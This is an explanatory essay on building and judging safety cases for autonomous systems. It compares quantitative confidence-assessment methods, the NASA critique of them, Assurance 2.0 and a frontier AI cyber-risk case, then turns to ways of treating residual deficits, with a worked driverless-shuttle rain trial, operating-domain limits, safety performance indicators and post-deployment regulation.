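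Incident data can reveal deficits that no reviewer imagined, and near misses can do so before anyone is hurt. But somebody has to compare each incident with the safety case. Before the Nimrod XV230 was lost, crews had seen fuel escape during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and leak in again further aft. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". BAE Systems and the ministry completed the safety case the following year without dealing properly with the danger.

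The shuttle's operator could check every unexpected event against the list of hazardous scenarios, even when nobody is hurt. Suppose the shuttle brakes sharply because a man is carrying a large mirror across the square. If the list doesn't include mirrors, the engineers should find out why their search missed them, and whether it missed glass doors and polished vans for the same reason, before the operator closes the report.

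## Can confidence in a safety case be measured?

Engineers who have removed many of the doubts about a safety case still have to decide whether the remaining doubts matter. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence in the case those doubts leave. People easily confuse the resulting number with the probability of an accident.

### The risk and the claim about the risk

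Suppose the shuttle's makers claim that it fails to stop for a pedestrian less than once in a million hours. That rate describes the shuttle, while a reviewer's 99% confidence in the claim would describe the case for believing it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this kind of confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. If 19 out of 20 past forecasts of a sunny day came true, that record justifies 95% confidence in tomorrow's forecast of sun.

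Doubt about a claim can matter far more than the rate in it. Suppose the reviewer's remaining 1% covers a mistake that would make the shuttle fail once in 1,000 hours. The probability of a failure in any given hour is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or 11 times the claimed rate. About 90% of this comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. If the makers lowered the claimed rate to once in a billion hours with the same 1% doubt, the total would fall by only 9%. Halving the doubt would cut it by 45%.

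Bloomfield and Rushby use a simpler version, in which a system without a dangerous fault never fails:

P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × (1 − P(no fault)).

Early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that a protection system was faulty, and typically wanted tests to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no fault, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have been enough. Aviation rules seem to assume that a faulty system will fail. Under that assumption, the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires engineers to be 99.9999999% confident that there is no fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible.

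### Four calculations for one small argument

To stop for someone six metres ahead, the shuttle needs sensors that detect the person at once and brakes that stop it within six metres. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in the detection claim and 90% confident in the braking claim, and want to know how confident they should be that both are true.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is

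0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd that also allows for "leakage", the chance that the conclusion is false even though the claims supporting it are true. For example, the link between the sensors and the brakes might be too slow. A leakage of 2% lowers the result to 0.838.

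The two claims may not be independent. Exceptionally heavy rain could both blind the sensors and lengthen the stopping distance. If there is a 3% chance of such rain, and it would make both claims false, simple multiplication counts that 3% twice. The correct result is

0.97 × (0.95/0.97) × (0.90/0.97) ≈ 0.881.

If the doubts don't overlap, confidence that both claims are true is 1 − (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.85. If every reason to doubt the detection claim is also a reason to doubt the braking claim, it is 0.90. Dependence therefore raises confidence slightly when both claims have to be true. It lowers confidence when engineers offer two lines of evidence for one claim and either would be enough. With doubts of 5% and 10%, independent lines would both be wrong only 0.5% of the time, but lines with a shared weakness could both be wrong up to 5% of the time.

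Dempster–Shafer theory divides confidence into belief, disbelief and an explicit share for ignorance, which add up to one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses a close relative of it called subjective logic. With *r* favourable results and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
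- ignorance = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

If the sensors pass all 38 tests, the engineers have 0.95 belief in the detection claim and 0.05 ignorance. If the brakes pass all 18 of theirs, the figures are 0.90 and 0.10. The simplest Dempster–Shafer rule for independent claims multiplies the beliefs, giving 0.855 belief in both claims, no disbelief and 0.145 ignorance. The probability that both are true could therefore be anywhere from 0.855 to 1.

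Engineers can use the share for ignorance to tell what kind of work remains. After 18 passes and no failures, they need more tests. If the brakes had instead passed 180 tests and failed 18, belief would still be 0.90, but disbelief would be 0.09 and ignorance only 0.01, so the engineers would need to improve the brakes.

Dependence between the two claims can again move the combined belief anywhere between 0.85 and 0.90. Reports can also depend on each other. If two reports each describe 18 different successful braking tests, pooling them raises belief to about 0.95. If both describe the same 18 tests, they should be averaged instead, and belief stays at 0.90. Engineers have to find out whether the tests are the same, because the numbers in the reports look identical in both cases.

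Goodenough and colleagues, who developed eliminative argumentation, proposed counting defeaters instead. They call this count a Baconian probability, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. If the engineers have removed three of four defeaters for the detection claim and five of six for the braking claim, they write the total as 8|10, which means "eight out of ten" and not 80%. If the two remaining defeaters turn out to be the same doubt about rain, the count becomes 8|9.

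The count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A team that discovers an eleventh doubt moves from 8|10 to 8|11, which looks worse although the team now knows more. A team can also make its count look better by splitting one easy doubt into three.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a safety argument with a record of failure-free operation. Ordinary Bayesian methods require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors can usually justify much less, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Many sets of probabilities fit such a statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

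Suppose the two claims give the engineers confidence *p* = 0.855 that the shuttle has no fault that would stop it braking for a pedestrian. It then stops for its first 10,000 pedestrians. If it does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that the fault stays hidden through 10,000 encounters. The probability that the shuttle also stops for the next 10,000 is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*²) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*).

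The least favourable value of *x* is about 0.48. A more common fault would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would be less of a threat to the next 10,000 pedestrians. With that value, the formula simplifies to

2√*p* / (1 + √*p*) ≈ 0.961.

Dependence between the two claims can put *p* anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90, so the result can range from 0.959 to 0.974. If the engineers start with no confidence, the guaranteed figure is zero, however many encounters they have recorded. Bloomfield and Rushby say the method needs a starting confidence above 0.9 to be useful.

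The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful if most of them happened on similar dry mornings. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to test results that may be correlated.

This approach can reduce the failure-free distance that the 3/*r* formula requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that engineers who already have fairly high confidence in a vehicle might reduce it to a feasible level. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one extension uses safe operation before a software change as evidence about the changed vehicle, on the assumption that the change is an improvement. That assumption matters because a change can introduce faults, such as the school bus fault in Waymo's August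 2025 release.

### NASA's test of the calculations

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something closely related, and one used weighted averages. Most developers had supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then altered them, keeping the developers' weights and rules so that nobody could easily blame an odd result on misuse.

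One example, by Ayoub and colleagues, used Dempster–Shafer theory to argue that a system was safe because its engineers had dealt with two hazards. Graydon and Holloway increased the number to 21, then made the evidence about hazard 20 strongly unfavourable:

| Version of the example | Calculated support for the safety claim |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with favourable evidence about each | 0.801 |
| The same, but with strongly unfavourable evidence about hazard 20 | 0.765 |
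| The same unfavourable evidence, with hazards 1 to 19 described as a single hazard | 0.079 |

Evidence that one hazard was uncontrolled barely changed the result, because good evidence about the other hazards masked it. Grouping 19 hazards under one name sharply reduced support for the safety claim, even though the system was unchanged.

A Bayesian network technique by Zhao and colleagues accounted for whether the list of hazards was complete. In the published example, confidence in the list was 85%, and the calculated confidence that the system was safe was 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. If the list is almost certainly incomplete, there is no good reason to be 86% confident in an argument that addresses only the hazards on it.

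Another technique relied on a questionnaire about the people who compile and check the hazard list. The answers recorded whether information about these people's competence existed, but not what it showed. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could therefore receive a rating of "very high".

Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three, which had no published example that they could suitably alter. They objected that nobody had shown that typical analysts would get trustworthy answers from these techniques, though they did not conclude that the underlying mathematics was wrong. They thought nobody should rely on one of these techniques to decide whether a critical system enters service.

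The best evidence in favour of measuring confidence came from an experiment with 31 master's students. One technique's answers differed from the students' judgements by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. But the developers used the same experiment to set up the technique and to test it, and nobody knows whether the students' judgements were right.

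### How advocates have replied

Graydon and Holloway accept that the techniques may work in ordinary cases and fail only in contrived ones, but showing this would take studies of typical analysts working on typical arguments. They also warn that a number of unknown quality may be riskier than a verbal judgement, because its apparent precision leads people to trust it more. This is their answer to the argument that engineers have to assess confidence somehow.

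Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they try to judge at once whether the reasoning is sound and how strongly the evidence supports it. They want reviewers to judge soundness first, as a yes-or-no question, and to calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. The argument with strong evidence against hazard 20 would fail the soundness check, so reviewers would not calculate its confidence of 0.765.

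This answers that example well. It helps less with the incomplete hazard list, because reviewers would have to judge whether the list was good enough before calculating anything. As of their May 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on NASA's examples, but they intended to once their tools were complete.

Diemert and Weber address a different NASA criticism, that the techniques might take too much work for a full-sized safety case. For an argument with about 350 elements, they estimate 14 hours for a Bayesian network, 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 for Certus, their own method, which uses verbal levels of belief. They calculated these hours from a model and did not time anyone doing the work. The Certus total includes 11 hours for assessing 132 items of evidence, assuming five minutes each. At half an hour each, the total would be about 68 hours, which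 is still modest for a large project.

Other researchers use labels instead of numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each basic claim "true", "false" or "uncertain". They use "true" or "false" only when the evidence is strong, or when the claim is reasonable to assume and concerns something that someone can reliably control. If the braking claim is uncertain, so is the conclusion that the shuttle stops in time, however good the sensors are. This prevents good evidence about one hazard from masking bad evidence about another. But an argument with one small doubt gets the same label as one with fifty serious doubts, and the developers have not yet tested the method on real cases.

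### Assurance 2.0

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby was optimistic about probabilistic methods but acknowledged that there was no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments, in which true premises make a conclusion only probable. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby set out a framework meant to avoid most inductive steps.

In this framework, a conclusion should follow with certainty whenever the claims beneath it are true. Safety case authors add a side-claim to cover whatever else a step needs. "The shuttle stops for pedestrians" does not by itself guarantee "the shuttle is acceptably safe", but it does when combined with a side-claim that every other danger on the route is acceptably small. The doubt remains, but it is now written down as a claim that somebody has to support. Authors may keep an inductive step only as an exception.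 Even a deductive argument is no more certain than its premises, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect to be well supported but not beyond all doubt.

One way to judge evidence is by how surprising it would be if the claim were false. Suppose sound brakes pass a gentle test on a dry road 99% of the time and faulty brakes pass it 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the brakes are sound by only 99/90 = 1.1. If sound brakes also pass a hard test on a wet road 99% of the time, but faulty brakes pass it only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.9. An engineer who was already confident in the brakes would still be confident after a pass on either test, but only the wet-road pass is strong evidence that they are sound.

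Authors also have to look for doubts and record how they resolved each one. If a doubt remains, such as whether a design that tolerates two faults might suffer three at once, they either accept the risk openly or change the system.

The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system. Unlike a score of 0.86, this gives engineers a rule for when to stop. But it relies on their judgement of what is credible, and the people who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" might sincerely have said that nothing credible would change their minds.

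Assurance 2.0 also includes two simple calculations for arguments already judged sound. One multiplies the confidence in all the supporting claims, and the other adds up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby apply both to a large argument in which each claim rests on four others and engineers are 99% confident in every item at the bottom. With multiplication, confidence falls to 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. With addition, it reaches zero at the fourth level.

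Airliners are much safer than such figures suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the calculations ignore how these systems work. A flight control computer repeats its calculations many times a second and soon corrects small errors, and backup systems mask others. More thorough arguments also tend to score lower, because every extra claim with any doubt attached reduces the total. Adjusting the figures by hand can compensate for this, but it makes the result more subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the numbers mainly to find weak parts of an argument and to compare alternatives.

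### An application to frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case template for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The template's top claim was that deploying a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk, mainly because the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm.

They examined a small part of the case, which claimed that the developer could detect a previously unseen kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect it, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. Seven elements of this part needed a probability. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying the probabilities gave 0.17. The other method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than one.

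The authors would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements to reach 95% confidence in this small part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They considered this extremely difficult, because many of the judgements concern future attackers and there is little data to base them on. The elements are also not independent. The same team and budget might support both attack detection and the shutdown, so a staff shortage could weaken both.

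Barrett and colleagues had no human experts to supply probabilities, so they tried using language models instead, in an established procedure for combining expert opinions. They value this approach because others can repeat it and read the reasoning. But repeating it shows only that its answers are consistent, and several copies of a language model may share the same mistaken assumption.

They concluded that developers should not expect a trustworthy absolute figure for confidence in the whole case. They still recommended the process because trying to assign numbers exposed weaknesses and improved the safety case. They suggested that a more realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them.

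### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years' experience in the field. All 19 had relied on review by other people. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

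Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that the methods gave trustworthy results, or that anyone could reliably turn a judgement about evidence into a number. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others did not know how to use the result. If a calculation gives 0.82, and more work raises it to 0.87, nobody has established whether either figure is high enough to deploy a system. One participant worried about having to explain to a regulator where a figure of 86% came from.

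Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Eleven of the thirteen critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Their views help explain why few projects use the methods, but are weaker evidence about whether the methods work.

The participants did not object to assessing confidence in general, and sixteen thought it should be mandatory or recommended. One said a search for defeaters revealed about 25 problems that the company's earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. But participants also said it was unclear when to stop looking for defeaters, and one thought the industry trusted peer review too much.

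### Comparing options and missing hazards

Numbers are most useful for comparing options within one argument. Suppose the shuttle's makers can afford one more series of tests. They expect that testing the sensors would raise confidence in detection from 0.95 to 0.98, and that testing the brakes would raise confidence in braking from 0.90 to 0.97:

| Option | Doubts don't overlap | Claims are independent | Doubts overlap as much as possible |
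|---|---|---|---|
| Test the sensors | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Test the brakes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Testing the brakes is better in every column, so the makers can choose it without knowing how the two claims depend on each other or believing that any of these figures is the true probability. Barrett and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first. Removing a doubt about how quickly the developer would detect an attack raised their total from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing a doubt about pressure on managers to keep the model online raised it only to 0.20.

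A calculation cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of, because no claim refers to it. Engineers can add a general claim that the hazard list is complete, but its probability would be a guess about things they have not imagined. If they add this claim with 80% confidence, the shuttle's 0.855 falls to 0.684. Engineers who leave it out therefore report higher confidence, although the shuttle is no safer and they know no more about it.

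## What can be done about a deficit that cannot be closed?

Some deficits remain after every reasonable search and test. The driverless shuttle's engineers, for example, still think there is a 10% chance that heavy rain makes all 500 of their vehicles miss pedestrians. They have to decide whether to run the service anyway, and under what conditions.

### Four treatments

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues listed four actions that engineers can take to reduce a deficit. The University of York's later guidance on autonomous systems also lists four, but it merges two of the earlier ones and adds accepting the risk:

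| Treatment | 2011 paper | York's later list | For the shuttle in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Included | Included, along with changes to the requirements | Fit a radar that can apply the brakes by itself |
| Restrict operation | Included | Included | Keep the shuttles in the depot when it rains |
| Obtain more information | Two actions: change the safety argument, for example by adding independent evidence, or add evidence to the confidence argument | One action | Drive in the rain with a supervisor on board |
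| Accept the risk | Not an action, but a separate judgement about what remains | Included | Run the service in heavy rain despite the doubt |

A new radar or a rule about driving in rain would make it less important whether the lidar filter removes people from the data, but the engineers still would not know whether it does. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend a hardware backup when nobody can practically demonstrate that the software is safe enough. More information can narrow the gap in knowledge. Accepting the deficit changes neither the vehicle nor what people know about it.

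The 2011 paper treats toleration separately because engineers could gather evidence forever. At some point they have to judge that they have done enough, and show that their effort reflects the risk associated with the deficit. York's list puts acceptance beside the other three options, which could tempt a busy team to choose it first because it takes no work. The guidance requires that no deficit present an unacceptable risk, but its short list does not explain how to tell whether a risk is acceptable. The 2009 guidance for UK defence software offers a test.

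### The test of proportion

According to Menon and colleagues, engineers first judge how important the affected claim is to the whole safety argument, and then how much the missing information could change their confidence in it. They use these judgments to place the deficit in one of three categories. A broadly acceptable deficit has a negligible effect and needs no more work. If a deficit is intolerable, no saving can justify leaving it. A deficit between these extremes may remain only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the benefit.

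The test adapts the British safety principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Menon and colleagues suggest that confidence should likewise be as high as reasonably practicable. They describe engineers as "buying" information, and engineers should be willing to pay more for it when a deficit has a greater effect.

Suppose the extra radar costs £3,000 per shuttle, or £1.5 million for the fleet, and would prevent every failure the rain weakness might cause. If the weakness exists, the fleet will have about 20 harmful events a year. With a 10% chance that it exists, the radar would prevent an average of 2 events a year, or 20 over ten years, at a cost of £75,000 each. Few people would call that out of proportion to preventing an injury. If the engineers thought the chance was only 0.01%, the radar would prevent an average of 0.02 events over ten years, at £75 million each,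 and the operator could probably prevent more injuries by spending the money elsewhere.

Menon and colleagues accept that such calculations are possible in theory but think a qualitative judgement is often more useful. Either way, the engineers should write down why they consider the remaining deficit acceptable.

### When nobody can justify the deficit

The 2009 guidance also sets out what to do if a deficit fails this test. The project enters a "containment phase" when the developers cannot justify the deficit and do not expect their planned work to help. They report its known effects on the software and the whole system, and compare ways of addressing it. Managers then choose among three outcomes, and carrying on unchanged is not one of them:

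- **Manage the risk further.** The team may add new safety work. If that isn't feasible, development can continue only if other parts of the system can compensate, which requires approval across the whole system.
- **Stop and repeat earlier work.** Managers choose this if the deficit could make all later development worthless.
- **End the process.** If nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit, the remaining step is to consider using the software in different circumstances. If that fails too, the project ends.

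The guidance requires managers to evaluate every reasonable alternative before they end a project, and to record who made each decision. A project can reach acceptance only if they judge its safety argument acceptable. Managers who have already spent most of the budget will find it hard to reject the argument, so the rule is most useful early in a project.

Regulators have a similar last resort, which is to prohibit the system. Burton and McDermid suggest that if no standard covers a system, its makers may argue that other measures make it equally safe, and that regulators should prohibit it if the makers cannot do so. They acknowledge that this might seem draconian.

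### Can experts estimate the risk of what they don't know?

The proportion test depends on somebody's estimate of the doubt. In the radar example, the cost of preventing an event rose a thousandfold when the estimate fell from 10% to 0.01%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the filter. Critics can reasonably object that experts who knew enough to make this estimate would not have a deficit. Menon and colleagues advise teams to seek expert help if they cannot form a judgement, but this only passes the problem to someone else.

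The objection is weaker when the decision does not require an exact figure. Suppose the operator is willing to spend £1 million to prevent one harmful event. The radar is then worth buying if the chance of a weakness is above 0.75%, because at that chance it would prevent an average of 0.0075 × 20 × 10 = 1.5 events in ten years. The experts only have to say whether they are more than 99% sure that the filter works in a downpour, not choose between 5% and 20%. Testing it only in drizzle does not justify that much confidence. They can also study the consequences of a failure without knowing how likely it is, for example by tracing which other safeguards would still stop the shuttle.

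But experts can be confidently wrong about which side of such a threshold a risk falls on. The Nimrod project team classed the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 as tolerable. An outside reviewer who has nothing to gain from a low estimate offers some protection against such errors.

The objection is completely right about deficits that nobody has noticed. For those, engineers have to rely on precautions that protect against many kinds of surprise, such as low speeds, small fleets and an easy way to withdraw vehicles.

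### Thirty thousand hours in the rain

Suppose the engineers restrict the shuttles to dry weather at first. Forecasts are imperfect, so each vehicle still drives in heavy rain for about 4 hours a year, down from 400. The engineers remain just as unsure about the filter, but the fleet's exposure falls from 200,000 hours a year to 2,000, and the average number of harmful events falls from 2 a year to 0.02.

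The engineers then run a trial to reduce the doubt. Seventy-five shuttles each drive for 400 hours in heavy rain, 30,000 hours in total, with a supervisor on board who can brake. The engineers count a hazardous event whenever the shuttle would have caused harm without the supervisor. If they counted only injuries, they would miss the failures that a good supervisor kept from causing any.

If the weakness exists, they should expect one event per 10,000 hours, or three in the trial. The chance of seeing none would be

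e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

If the weakness does not exist, rain causes no events at all. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the engineers' original 10% doubt. After a trial with no hazardous event, the probability of a weakness is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.0055,

or about 0.55%. Running the whole fleet in heavy rain would now lead to an average of about 0.11 harmful events a year instead of 2. In the remaining 0.55% of cases, it would still lead to about 20.

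The result does not depend much on the original guess. Engineers who began with a 50% doubt would end with 4.7%. But a single event would show that the weakness exists, so the engineers would keep the restriction while they looked for the cause.

The result depends much more on whether the rain was representative. Hawkins and Kelly write in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* that field experience is limited as evidence because it may not have exposed every relevant error, and its conditions may differ from those of the target system. Suppose the weakness appears only in cloudbursts, and the supervisors called the shuttles in whenever the weather became very bad. If the trial had only a tenth of the cloudburst driving that normal service would have, the 30,000 hours count as 3,000. A fleet with the weakness would then have a 74% chance of a clean record,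 and the doubt would fall only from 10% to 7.6%. The same would happen if the weakness caused harm a tenth as often as the engineers assumed. They should therefore record how hard it rained, how dark it was and how many people were about, and compare this with the conditions they expect in service.

A change to the software can undo much of what the trial achieved. Suppose the engineers improve the filter after the trial, and the new version has a 5% chance of introducing a new weakness in rain. The total doubt rises from 0.55% to about 5.5%, and almost all of it now concerns the new version, which has never driven in the rain. Extensions of conservative Bayesian inference may allow some of the hours driven with the old version to count as evidence for the new one. Freezing the filter during the trial would avoid this problem but delay any improvement.

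If the trial was sound, the operator could allow 50 shuttles to drive in heavy rain without supervisors for a year before releasing the rest. Another 20,000 hours without an event would reduce the doubt to about 0.075%. York's guidance recommends removing restrictions gradually in this way, as engineers learn more from operation.

### Leaving the operating domain

A rule that shuttles drive only in dry weather does not protect people if heavy rain starts while a shuttle is halfway across the square. The York guidance known as SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, therefore calls for evidence that the system recognises when it is leaving its operating domain, that any change of control is safe, and that the system remains sufficiently safe outside the domain.

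Recognising the boundary is difficult because conditions usually change gradually. In one of the guidance's examples, engineers have approved a farm robot for rain but not for snow. As the temperature drops, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot tell when it has left the conditions it was approved for. Sometimes a system can't measure a condition directly and has to use a substitute. A car might use the rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers and treat the threshold for fast wiping as its limit. This is acceptable if fast wiping starts before the rain reaches the permitted maximum, because the car then reacts early.

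Hawkins and colleagues recommend setting operating limits with a safety margin, since sensors are noisy, slow and liable to drift. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Even with a margin, a shuttle in intermittent drizzle might keep stopping and starting as its rain reading moves above and below the limit. To prevent this, it could treat itself as outside its operating domain for a minimum period after each reading above the limit. Engineers should examine what happens when the system approaches the boundary, crosses it and comes back, and whether recognising the boundary too early, too late or by mistake could be dangerous.

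Handing control to a person is often a poor response. The guidance reports that a driver who takes over from an autonomous car can need about 35 seconds to steer steadily. Even at 25 km/h, the shuttle would travel about 240 metres in that time. Automation complacency is also a risk, and people lose their skills through lack of practice, yet the situations in which they have to act are usually difficult. Someone who misunderstands what the system is doing may even take over when it is behaving safely.

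For the shuttle, the European Commission's regulation removes much of this choice. A remote operator may request a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. The system must therefore be able to reach a lower-risk state by itself. The regulation calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre and defines it as stopping the vehicle in a safe condition.

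Hawkins and colleagues use the broader idea of a minimum risk strategy, which may not involve stopping. A submersible that has sunk too deep should rise, and a satellite that loses contact with the ground should turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. A car cannot leave bad weather so easily. The shuttle may block an ambulance if it stops where it is in the cloudburst, but if it drives on, it relies on the lidar filter that the engineers doubt. It could crawl to the nearest lay-by at 5 km/h, a speed at which it can stop in about half a metre, with a bumper that applies the brakes on contact. The engineers would have to test this behaviour in heavy rain, even though they have excluded it from the service's operating conditions.

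According to the guidance, engineers can analyse conditions outside the domain only if they can imagine them. The boundary also cannot be recognised perfectly, so a restriction reduces exposure to a deficit but seldom eliminates it.

### Testing the safety case while the system is in use

UL 4600, a voluntary US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking their safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and the developers have to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. For the shuttle, indicators might include:

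| Assumption in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in service resemble those in the recordings. | Percentage of pedestrians who are children | More than one percentage point above the recordings |
| The shuttles seldom drive in heavy rain. | Average hours in heavy rain per shuttle | More than 4 a year |
| Remote operators answer the shuttle's questions correctly. | Wrong answers in a sample that a colleague has checked | More than 1 in 1,000 |

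An ordinary performance figure, such as injuries per million kilometres, can look excellent for months while one of these assumptions is false. On the first day of the school holidays, the first indicator would have exposed the flaw in the term-time recordings. Counting every time a Waymo vehicle drove past a stopped school bus would have tested the claim that Waymo's vehicles stay stopped.

Burton and McDermid propose similar indicators for the surroundings, the vehicle, its interactions with people, and the safety case itself. They prefer leading indicators, which change before an accident, to lagging ones such as crash counts, but warn that people often discover useful leading indicators only after the accident. If an indicator reveals a problem, developers can gather more evidence, change the system or restrict its operating domain. In 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data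 on the car industry doing this. A later proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add industry documents on safety performance indicators to the UN's guidance.

Indicators can miss failures because, as Burton and McDermid note, some observations pass through the system that the engineers are trying to check. In the rain example, if the filter deletes a woman in a dark coat, the shuttle's log will show an empty square and no near miss. A fixed camera in the square, or a supervisor who writes down what happened, could show what the shuttle failed to detect. Indicators also test only the assumptions that somebody has written down.

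### What the law requires after deployment

Lawmakers increasingly expect manufacturers to keep collecting evidence once a vehicle is on the road. The European regulation requires manufacturers to show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. It also requires them to have a safety management system and to report data on the driving system's safety in use to the authorities that approved it.

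The new UN rules support the monitoring of vehicles in service by requiring performance reports and records of safety-relevant data, according to UN News. But the rules are not yet binding. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

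In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor self-driving vehicles and publish a report on their performance every year. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the Act also gives powers to demand data, penalise companies and investigate incidents independently. Under the draft principles, vehicles should operate only within the limits they were designed for and have a strategy for when they might exceed them. The government decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one.

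Much of this system is not yet working. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of the Act still depended on further regulations in July, but a permit scheme for passenger services had been in force since May. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026) reports that the first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, so the authorities can reconsider early.

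US federal law relies more on correcting problems than on approving vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA and recall vehicles with safety defects. NHTSA can also demand information and check whether a remedy worked, as it is doing with Waymo. These duties begin mainly after something has gone wrong, so a company can leave an assumption untested as long as no crash or defect draws attention to it. Some states, including California, add their own permit requirements.

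A second UN text, a global technical regulation, could bring US practice closer to Europe's. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a framework that emphasises the safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that it includes monitoring and reporting after deployment. According to UNECE's session reports, the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. American companies would have to follow the regulation only if US regulators wrote it into national rules.

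How regulators use the data matters as much as the duty to collect it. Burton and McDermid describe a UK proposal in which a regulator compares the observed accident rate with a target. If one manufacturer's vehicles do badly, the regulator works with that company to improve them. If every manufacturer's vehicles have the same problem, the regulator considers whether the rules are at fault.

### Who bears the risk while the developer learns?

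Gradual deployment lets passengers benefit from a service before its developers have complete evidence, and produces evidence that a test track could not. The British government rejected a safety standard above that of a careful and competent driver partly because it expected the extra requirements to delay the road safety benefits of self-driving vehicles. The argument against delay is strong for a system with a record like Waymo's, because human drivers injure more people, but much weaker for a new shuttle, whose safety benefits the trial is partly meant to establish.

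The main objection is that the public bears the risk while the developer gains the knowledge. A passenger chooses to board the shuttle, but a shopper in the square has not agreed to help test a lidar filter. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that occupants and other road users are exposed to the risk of an autonomous car, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable. They conclude that developers should document and communicate the basis for that judgment. This would inform the shoppers about the risk but would not give them a say in it.

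The size of the trial determines how much harm it could do. Suppose the rain weakness exists, nobody is supervising, and the operator takes three months to recognise the pattern and withdraw the shuttles. The full fleet of 500 would cause about five harmful events in that time, while 75 shuttles would cause fewer than one. Supervisors would reduce the number further if they stayed alert, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not. A small, supervised trial is therefore much easier to defend than a full launch, even though both gather evidence on public roads.

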